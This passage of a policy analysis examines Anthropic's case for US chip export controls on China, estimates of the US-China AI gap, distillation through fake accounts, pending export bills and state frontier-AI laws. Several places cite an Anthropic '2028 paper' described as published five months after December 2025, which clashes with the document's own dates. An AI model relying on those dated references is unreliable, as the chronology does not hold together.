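The effect on the quality of Chinese models is less clear. Epoch combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 in July 2025, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 four months later with roughly a hundredth of the training compute. At Amodei's rate, better methods cut the compute needed fourfold a year, so four months of progress would explain a factor of only 1.6. Part of the rest is probably waste at xAI, since GPT-5 scored 150 with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute, and training compute is an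 imperfect measure. Still, the gap in scores was far smaller than the gap in computing power.

Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese developers train their models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. It says they open accounts under false names to get around its access controls. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 such accounts.

If an exchange averages a thousand tokens, 16 million exchanges total 16 billion tokens. A large training run uses some 33 trillion, about two thousand times as many. Distillation on this scale can't replace the basic training in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It is more useful afterwards, when developers teach the model to reason and to carry out long tasks. A Chinese company that trains its model on good answers from a better one benefits from another company's expensive trial and error. It mainly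 saves experiments, which would otherwise take a lot of its computing power. Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls would hamper distillation too, because it still requires a minimum amount of compute.

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much distillation has helped Chinese models. In the 2028 paper, Anthropic relies on a former ByteDance researcher, who called distillation a shortcut, and on a Chinese state-owned outlet, which described it as a "back door" for the country's developers. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attacked the paper in his newsletter ChinAI, in a piece titled *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He pointed out that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic, but it is irrelevant to whether distillation works. Ding also made the more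 practical point that Anthropic defines distillation so broadly that a law against it could hurt American developers as well.

### How long the lead should be, and how long it is

Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the leaks in its chip controls. It also cites "one study" estimating that tighter controls would give America roughly eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. It doesn't explain how the additional computing power would produce that lead, but a rough calculation can connect the two.

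Multiply a country's computing power by the efficiency of its methods and call the result its effective compute. China will reach America's present level when its own effective compute has grown by the factor that separates the two countries now:

lag in years ≈ log(US advantage) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of China's effective compute)

If China got no more chips, its effective compute would grow only through better methods, which Amodei says multiply it by four each year. McGuire puts the growth in compute used for frontier training runs at 4.2 times a year since 2018. If Chinese runs also grew at that rate, better methods and added compute together would multiply China's effective compute by about 17 each year.

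| US advantage in computing power | Lag if China gets no more chips | Lag if Chinese training runs grow 4.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 (about the present level) | 17 months | 8 months |
| 11 to 1 (with tighter controls) | 21 months | 10 months |

Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is possible only if China's supply of chips grows much more slowly than America's needs have grown. Going from seven to eleven adds just two to four months. The calculation is crude because it treats all of a country's chips as if they went into one training run, although American companies use many of theirs to serve customers. It also assumes that Chinese developers find or copy new methods as fast as American ones.

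Several groups have tried to measure the gap between Chinese and American AI. Epoch AI compared the two countries' models on its capabilities index, and later used the same index to compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, the second comparison is a fair stand-in for the gap between the countries. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a similar comparison by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence's figures for the difference in performance, but does not convert them into a time lag.

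| Period | Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and US models | 7 months on average; between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Chinese and US models | 10–15% on average | *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* |
| January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | Chinese and US models | 6% | *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* |
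| September 2026 | Chinese open-weight and US models | 4 months | Tom's Hardware |

All of this puts the gap at or below the bottom of the calculated range. Smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation could each help explain that, but the formula may also be wrong.

On 17 July 2026, the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot said the model came close to Anthropic's Fable. That same week, an unnamed Anthropic executive had put the company's lead over Chinese competitors at six to twelve months. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the model-ranking site Arena, said that Chinese models used to trail by six to nine months and might now be only two or three months behind. Both estimates appear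 in 观察者网's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese news site's digest of American coverage.

Unlike DeepSeek's models, Kimi K3 was not strikingly cheap, and its enormous size suggests that Chinese developers, too, use efficiency gains to build bigger models. That fits one half of Amodei's argument, but the model is harder to reconcile with the idea that Chinese developers lack the chips to build bigger models.

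How far Moonshot's next model trails American ones depends on how the gap is measured. In early December 2026, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had needed 93 days to reach the level of a closed American model. But it was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that companies release models at intervals, and a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an American one. The estimated lag therefore depends on whether an analyst compares it with the next American model up or the next one down. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's scores, which avoids that choice.

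A gap measured in months can also shrink while the gap in ability stays the same, because leading models that improve faster gain the same number of points in less time. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch's index and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145. In the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models were still about 8 points behind the best closed ones, but Epoch counted this as only four months. Public scores also leave out models that companies hold back, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026.

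### The missing comparison

Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how large these gaps would have been without them. Even a before-and-after comparison is difficult, because Epoch's series starts in 2023 and the United States had already restricted AI chips in October 2022. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months since the series began, with some version of the controls in force throughout.

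Supporters and critics can therefore both explain whatever happens. If Chinese models fall behind, supporters credit the controls, while critics can point to American money and an earlier start. Critics call the controls useless if Chinese models catch up, and supporters blame leaks in the controls. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, Amodei said that whether Chinese companies kept making near-frontier models would depend on whether they could get chips on a much larger scale. They did keep up, and Epoch estimates that China got many more chips, a good part of them illegally. This fits Amodei's prediction, but the prediction is hard to test because almost any result would fit it as long as nobody knows how much computing power the companies smuggle and rent.

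The missing comparison can be roughly estimated from Nvidia's sales before the controls, when it earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. If China now had a similar share of the world's AI computing power, the American advantage would be about three to one instead of seven to one. The formula above would then give a lag of five to ten months instead of eight to seventeen, so the controls would account for about four to seven months of the lag. The true figure is probably lower, because the formula overstates the gap that Epoch measured and Nvidia's revenue back then included a lot of gaming hardware. But an effect of a few months would fit the evidence on chip production, the grey-market prices and the modest size of the actual lead.

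The November 2026 rule on rented data centres may provide a better test of Anthropic's explanation once the deadline for existing suppliers passes in February 2027. If rented chips have been keeping Chinese developers close and BIS refuses most of the applications, the gap should widen over the following year or so. Anthropic's explanation will look much weaker if it doesn't.

### What a lead would do to Chinese power

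The last claim in the chain is more about politics than chips. Amodei argued in 2025 that if China gets millions of chips, both it and the United States will have what he calls "countries of geniuses in a datacenter", and China could pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China doesn't get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies will have such systems, at least for a while. He added that the aim was to prevent military dominance, not to keep the medical or scientific benefits of AI from anyone.

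Anthropic gave more reasons in the 2028 paper. Dictators have always needed people to do their surveillance and policing, and those people can refuse, but AI could replace them. The Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also expects the country that leads in AI to set the rules for everyone else, and it worries that a close race would discourage safety work.

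Of these dangers, a lead of a year or two would help most against cyberattacks. Mythos Preview can find software flaws and combine them into an attack, and with its help Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox in one month than in all of 2025. If China gets the same ability a year later, many of the flaws will be gone. The lead would help less against repression. Anthropic's main example is the facial recognition and mass surveillance in Xinjiang, which China built without any frontier model. More advanced AI would make such a system cheaper and more thorough, but chip controls would only postpone that by the length of the lead.

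Ding rejects the assumption that better models quickly turn into national power. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote that a government could use a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding studied how earlier general-purpose technologies spread and found that electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. He also doubts that China would put AI to use faster than America, since Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. If he is right, a gap of a few months between models matters little, and the long-term drawbacks of the controls, such as a more independent Chinese chip industry, matter much more.

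Ding also mocks Anthropic for moving its forecast for the arrival of transformative AI from 2026–2027 to 2028. A delay of about a year hardly discredits the forecast. His evidence on slow adoption is stronger, but it comes from technologies that could not help build their own successors. Ding concedes that AI might differ here, but cites an OpenAI team that had AI write all the code for a product and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up that code.

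## The export-control bills and Anthropic's lobbying for them

The Trump administration reversed its policy on chip sales to China several times in 2025, without a vote in Congress. Four bills would limit its freedom to do so. Anthropic publicly supports three of them: the AI OVERWATCH Act, which covers chip sales; the Chip Security Act, on smuggling; and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking machines. The fourth, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House of Representatives and deals with Chinese companies that use American chips over a network.

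### A say for Congress over chip sales

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress the kind of oversight over AI chips that it already has over arms sales. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*, his original version let companies sell chips up to the level of the H20 without a licence, except to blacklisted buyers. Faster chips needed both a licence from BIS and approval from Congress. Anthropic had asked for stricter controls on the H20 in 2025.

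Lawmakers have since negotiated a different text. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the bill would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, instead describes the 18 months as a review period, shortened from two years, that must pass before the Commerce Department can approve a licence. The two accounts describe nearly the same restriction on Blackwell chips, but for the H200 the difference between 30 days and 18 months would matter a great deal.

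Very little would change at first, because BIS already presumes it will refuse licences for chips stronger than the H200. But BIS could no longer drop that presumption with a new rule, as it did for the H200 in January 2026.

The 30-day window gives Congress little power to stop a sale. Congress blocks an arms sale by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If the chip bill follows the same procedure, a president who wants to allow H200 sales to China will nearly always be able to. But the administration would have to tell Congress first, and the publicity might stop some sales.

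### Smuggled chips, chipmaking machines and rented chips

Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to insist on one of two checks for advanced AI chips that leave the country: tracking where they are or monitoring inventories of them.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's reply within ten milliseconds of sending its message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it can't be in Beijing. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal's speed allows. Inventory monitoring would presumably be easier to cheat, since it depends more on the owner's records.

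Tracking would help against smuggling, but it would not stop a Chinese customer from remotely using a chip that stays in Malaysia, where its owner said it would be.

The MATCH Act is meant to limit China's ability to make its own chips by restricting the sale and servicing of equipment from ASML and from Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company. Allied governments would get 150 days to bring their own export controls into line. China already can't legally buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, but Faisal reports that ASML still expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, which must mean older machines and servicing.

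Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. An earlier draft of the bill banned servicing restricted machines in China outright. Under the negotiated text, a company such as ASML would need American permission to service them. How much this softens the bill depends on how officials treat applications. A presumption of denial would bring back most of the ban.

Anthropic had asked for something like the MATCH Act in December 2025, when its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified to a Senate subcommittee. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called chipmaking equipment the most durable leverage in the AI race. He argued that China can stockpile or smuggle finished chips but would struggle to copy a full set of machines, which would let it produce chips for years. He wanted allied controls to match American ones and Chinese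 factories to lose access to allied tools, components and servicing.

The remote-access bill covers rented chips, which the November 2026 rule already restricts. But BIS could withdraw that rule as easily as it issued it, and an act of Congress would be harder to undo. According to Faisal, the negotiated AI OVERWATCH Act also contains language on remote access, backed by Senator Dave McCormick, so some limits on remote access could become law even if the remote-access bill stalls in the Senate.

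Chhabra also asked Congress to close the remote-access loophole, though he named no bill. His only specific proposal on remote access was that Congress and the administration should consider restricting access to frontier models for companies headquartered in China. Anthropic had already cut off such companies and their majority-owned subsidiaries abroad in September 2025, so a law would extend that restriction to its competitors.

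### The route through the defence bill

Few bills of this kind pass on their own, so their sponsors want to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bills, is the source for the committee votes in the table.

| Bill | Progress in the House | Place in the defence bill, early December 2026 |
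|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Foreign Affairs Committee, 42–2, 21 January 2026 | Leaders have agreed to include it |
| Chip Security Act | Foreign Affairs Committee, 42–0, 26 March 2026 | Leaders have agreed to include it |
| MATCH Act | Foreign Affairs Committee, with bipartisan support | Leaders have agreed to include it |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the full House | Similar language in the AI OVERWATCH Act |

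In mid-July 2026, the senators managing the defence bill put the first three into their package of amendments, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, leads the push for the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate. A week later the House passed its own version of the defence bill, and the two chambers then had to agree on a common text.

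Semafor reported that the White House opposed the three bills, although Curi writes that it gave technical assistance on them before they went into the Senate package. Both reports can be true, because officials often help draft bills they oppose. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence bill.

In November, a scandal over Huang's ties to a businesswoman weakened Nvidia's position. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, though Huang disputes that she is a Chinese agent. On 12 November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus on limiting chip exports was growing, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

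Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. He gave it on 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. He had not signalled support for the bills before, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the Democrat who questioned Huang at the hearing, backs all three bills. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, so its terms could still change. Both chambers must then pass it and the president must sign it.

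### What Anthropic did for the bills

Anthropic had been objecting to the administration's reversals since July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan soon after reopening H20 sales. Anthropic praised much of the plan but wrote that exporting the H20 would "squander an opportunity to extend American AI dominance". It conceded that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power, but said they lacked the H20's memory bandwidth and that Huawei could not make enough of them.

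Chhabra's testimony in December 2025 was more ambitious. He told the senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China could catch up. He said the administration had been right to keep Blackwell chips out of China and should now block sales of anything close to them, such as the H200. He thought relaxing the controls might one day look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. Trump approved H200 sales later that month.

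Some of Chhabra's figures were too favourable to his case. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and companies made perhaps a hundred times as many. Together, these figures imply an advantage of about 400 to one in new computing power. Five months later, Anthropic's 2028 paper put Huawei's expected output for 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's, a ratio of 25 to one. Huawei's growth between the two years explains only a small part of the difference.

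Amodei used stronger language at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison conveys how dangerous he expects AI to become, but it fits chips poorly. Chips become a strategic threat only in very large numbers, and most of their uses are harmless, whereas a single warhead can destroy a city. The bills reflect this difference by setting rules that vary with a chip's speed, destination and user.

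Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) over a letter the trade association sent about the bills, Curi reported on 8 September. ITI represents much of the technology industry in Washington, including Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Its letter, sent on 3 September 2026, asked the House and Senate armed services committees to take all three bills out of the defence bill.

An ITI spokesperson said that Anthropic had left because of the members' "broad consensus position" against the bills. ITI (2025) had called itself in an earlier letter a consensus-driven organisation that expresses its members' collective opinions. If Anthropic had stayed, it would therefore have been associated with a campaign against bills it supported. Its departure also made it harder for ITI to present its view as the whole AI industry's.

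The exit probably changed few votes, because the bills had been in the Senate package since July, with support from both parties and from conservative groups such as Heritage Action. *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (Reuters, 2026) better explains the bills' improved chances by noting that the allegations hurt Nvidia, which had done the most to stop the previous year's measure.

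### The industry's objections

ITI argued in its September letter that the bills would hurt American dominance in global markets, and called the 18-month period in the AI OVERWATCH Act "an eternity". SIA (2025), the semiconductor industry's trade association, warned in its letter against the GAIN AI Act that compliance would indefinitely pause legitimate sales abroad, which companies rely on to pay for research and new factories.

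The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, a letter from three conservative groups, replies that the United States should not trade away the economic and military advantages of computing power. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group, argues that smuggling, remote access, distillation and Chinese production will give Beijing those advantages unless Congress acts. Supporters also say that a statute would make the controls more durable than they are now, and the reversals of 2025 are good evidence for that.

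A ban on Blackwell sales would cost Nvidia very little now, because the company already expects no revenue from China. It would mainly lose the chance that a future policy change would reopen the market. ASML has more to lose, because it still earns a fifth of its revenue in China, but it is a Dutch company, so its sales don't bear on American dominance.

The objection to tracking chips is more serious, because tracking would affect customers worldwide. In *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the association ITI accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are, but fears that a government mandate would make American technology look like an instrument of the US state and drive foreign buyers to other suppliers. A ministry in Brazil or Indonesia, for example, might well dislike chips that report their location under American law.

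Nvidia has since undermined this argument. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's hearing, it announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Foreign customers who object to American monitoring will object to this software too. If Nvidia thinks it can require it without losing them, a legal requirement should not drive many more away.

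Nvidia also seems to have changed its position on the bills. At the hearing, Banks said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists the year before to fight his bill, and asked how Huang could now support it.

### Chips, not open-weight models

In July 2026 Amodei had to explain that he was campaigning against chip sales, not open-weight models. Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3, and US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI joined them, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had not signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

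Critics suspected that Anthropic wanted to protect its business, since it sells access to closed models. A few days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others warned that the largest companies could use scrutiny of open models to keep out competitors.

Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He argued that this danger did not depend on whether American businesses could download the model, and that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army and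 security services. He also feared cyberattacks and biological attacks, but said that banning American companies from using the models would not stop criminals from using them.

He proposed three other measures: no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with much of the industry letter but rejected its assumption that wide access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he wrote, attackers might be able to make a pandemic virus quickly from common materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

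Amodei's position is consistent but less neutral towards open models than it sounds. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and he wants to keep their developers from getting chips and from copying Claude's answers. If those policies work, American businesses will have fewer good open models to choose from, even without a ban.

Safety tests could also put open models at a disadvantage. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can add filters, monitor use or withdraw the model. These measures don't work reliably once people have downloaded the weights, so a strict test might keep the most capable open models off the American market. Amodei wanted to use the tests to find out whether open models are riskier. He also acknowledged that testing would have to be global to be effective, so he needs the Chinese government's cooperation while also wanting to deny it chips.

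## Disclosure and more data centres: what Anthropic asked for at home

In 2023 Anthropic wanted both chip controls and strict domestic rules. On 25 July that year, Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. He asked the government to secure the whole AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the trained models on companies' servers. He also wanted new models to pass safety tests "before they can be released to the public at all", according to the hearing record, *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

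His prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), went further and called for tests at regular checkpoints during training, so that developers could catch a dangerous ability early. Amodei warned that such standards might cause a "substantial slowdown" in AI development and that this "may be a necessary outcome". Bengio and Russell also wanted the government to license developers. Amodei didn't ask for licences or a compute cap, but under his proposal a model that failed its tests would have stayed off the market.

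Amodei presented the chip controls partly as a way to make these rules feasible. He argued that keeping China behind would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". Over the next two years Anthropic kept asking for the chip controls but asked for much less regulation of American developers than before.

### The letters on California's SB 1047

The change was already visible in 2024, when California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing the model and preventing a catastrophe. If the plan fell short of the bill's standards, the state could have sued for large penalties even if nobody had been harmed. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would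 have written guidance on what the plans should contain.

In a letter to the legislature on 23 July, signed by its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only with substantial changes. It agreed that developers should have to publish a plan, but wanted each company to decide what was in it. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a company had no plan, ignored it or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic also wanted to remove the Frontier Model Division from the bill, arguing that its officials would have no experience of building frontier models and might "simply be wrong" about what prevents a catastrophe.

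Anthropic proposed holding developers liable after harm occurred, instead of enforcing rules beforehand. If a terrorist used a model to carry out a mass attack, the quality of the developer's plan would help a court decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. A developer can train a model to refuse, so it has a duty that a laptop maker doesn't, and Anthropic accepted that nobody would hold the laptop maker responsible in the same situation.

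Liability would have given companies a reason to make their plans work without the state having to know how. But it applies only after the deaths it is meant to prevent, and the damage from a pandemic could far exceed what any company can pay.

Anthropic also asked to extend the deadline for reporting a safety incident from 72 hours to 15 days, and to drop a requirement that cloud companies check the identity of customers who buy a lot of compute. It said the checks duplicated federal requirements and had nothing to do with developer safety. Less than a year later, it was asking Washington to deal with Chinese customers who rent American chips, and such checks are an obvious tool for doing that.

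The legislature adopted many of the amendments and dropped the new agency. On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was "not certain of this". He still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred and that a state agency could set binding requirements for auditors. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

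In that second letter, Anthropic (2024) also said a good law should make developers disclose their safety practices and add "harder incentives", such as liability, insurance rules or private regulators. With disclosure alone, a company could publish a very weak plan and face only public disapproval. Anthropic thought detailed government rules might make sense later, perhaps in as little as two or three years.

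### The July 2025 transparency framework

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) set out a model law that Congress or a state could adopt. It would apply only to the largest developers. Anthropic suggested example cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything.

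A covered company would have to publish two kinds of document. The first, a Secure Development Framework, would explain how the company assesses and reduces the risk that its models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or cause harm by acting on their own against their developer's intentions. The company would certify its own compliance with the framework. The second, a system card, would summarise the tests on each new model, the results and any safeguards they made necessary. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* adds that companies could redact trade secrets and security details if they briefly justified each redaction, and would have to keep old frameworks for at least five years.

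The main offence would be for a company to make intentionally false or materially misleading statements about whether it was following its own framework. Making this illegal would also help employees, since whistleblower laws generally protect people who report violations of the law. Attorneys general could seek civil penalties for serious violations, but only after giving the company 30 days to correct them.

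Anthropic didn't propose a licence, approval before release or a cap on compute. Its announcement also didn't mention outside audits or a duty to report incidents. Axios' *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025) called this approach "light-touch", which is accurate, because a company could comply by promising very little and keeping that promise.

Amodei had pointed out this weakness to Newsom eleven months earlier, and the framework left out the stronger incentives he had wanted alongside disclosure. Ordinary liability law would still apply, but Anthropic no longer asked to strengthen it. The proposal would have stopped companies from withdrawing disclosures that were then voluntary, which matters if competition tempts them to say less. It would also have given lawmakers evidence for stricter rules, but it would have done little about a careless company that disclosed honestly.

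### The three state laws

California passed a law along these lines in 2025. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, SB 53, on 8 September, it praised Wiener for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and said the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier developers were already doing. The law therefore required little new from Anthropic, and mainly prevented its competitors from disclosing less.

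SB 53 goes beyond Anthropic's framework in some ways. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, the period Anthropic had requested for SB 1047. They must also give the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Anthropic wanted the law to require more detail about tests and to let regulators update the rules.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislature then rewrote the act to resemble California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Unlike California, New York gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act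 for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported the act, IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Both companies had backed it in the legislature, the Daily Herald reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the three laws and finds the same basic template in all of them:

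| | Anthropic's framework | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | About $100 million revenue or $1 billion spending (examples) | Over $500 million revenue | Over $500 million revenue | Over $500 million revenue |
| Training compute that brings a model under the law | No figure | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
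| Incident reports | Not mentioned | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with an anonymous reporting channel |
| Start | – | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks from 2028 |

The Illinois audit is the largest addition. The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, list every deviation and recommend improvements (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer must then publish a redacted version of the report. The auditor can expose a company that doesn't follow its own safety plan, but can't reject a weak plan or stop a release.

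By supporting SB 315, Anthropic also accepted the 72-hour deadline it had opposed in 2024, when it said such a short deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Illinois and New York can both fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. Such a company would probably worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit that cites the audit.

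The compute threshold may also miss important models. Anthropic called 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. Epoch AI's rough estimate puts OpenAI's GPT-5 below the threshold.

Anthropic would have preferred one national transparency standard to separate state laws. But in its July 2025 response to the White House's AI Action Plan, it opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws because Congress might never pass a national standard. A later Illinois law lets developers comply with an equivalent federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's. This makes a weak federal standard less useful to developers.

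### Fifty gigawatts

Besides disclosure rules, Anthropic wanted the government to help AI companies build much more computing power. In its March 2025 letter to the White House, it proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027, about a tenth of the electricity the United States uses on average.

Anthropic based the target on its forecast that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. Several developers would each need that much, plus more to serve customers. If an H200 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, five gigawatts can run about 3.5 million of them. Those chips could in a hundred days complete a training run more than a hundred times the 10^26 operations at which the state laws begin to apply.

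To reach the target, Anthropic asked federal agencies to speed up their reviews of new projects and approve transmission lines faster. Permits matter because a company can often build a data centre faster than it can get a power line to it. Anthropic also suggested putting power plants and data centres together on federal land, and spending some existing federal money on energy infrastructure. The administration's Action Plan promised to streamline permits for data centres and energy, which Anthropic applauded.

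Anthropic argued that without enough power at home, American developers would have to move abroad, where foreign governments could steal their models or put pressure on them. The concern is reasonable, and it fits the company's case for quotas on foreign data centres. But Anthropic was short of compute, so the request for more power also served its commercial interests. Granting it would also have sped up the development of the systems whose dangers Anthropic described in the same letter.

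A compute cap would limit computing power, whereas the faster permits Anthropic asked for would expand it. Anthropic could have asked Washington to make those permits conditional on safety, for example by reserving federal land for developers that passed independent tests, but it did not. In 2026 Amodei did accept that AI companies should cover any increase in electricity prices that their data centres cause.

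### Government tests and laboratory security

In its March 2025 letter, Anthropic asked the government to build up its own ability to test American and foreign models. It wanted the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department unit that tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. It also asked for national-security tests from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classified computers to run them on, and a team of experts to interpret the results. One of its reasons was DeepSeek's R1, which had answered most of Anthropic's questions about making biological weapons, even when the malicious purpose was obvious. Anthropic didn't think R1 was capable enough to be dangerous, but a later model that answered such questions as readily might be.

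Anthropic proposed keeping testing voluntary for the time being. It wrote that developers should be "required" to test if evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, and that the government first needed the means to gather that evidence. In 2023, Amodei had wanted mandatory tests that could keep a model off the market. The administration kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so Anthropic largely got what it wanted on testing.

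Its requests on laboratory security changed in a similar way. Amodei had told the Senate that companies like his "should have to comply with stringent cybersecurity standards". In 2025 Anthropic asked for intelligence agencies to share threat information, faster security clearances and new NIST standards, including one for encrypting a model's weights while it runs. It also suggested that the government favour secure suppliers when buying AI systems, to encourage companies to improve their security.

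That is a surprisingly mild request in a letter about export controls. Anthropic warned that the theft of even one frontier model could seriously damage the controls, because the thief would have the model without needing the chips to train it. Yet under Anthropic's proposals, an AI company with poor security would mainly risk losing government contracts, whereas a chip exporter that ignored the rules would be breaking the law.

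### The case for waiting

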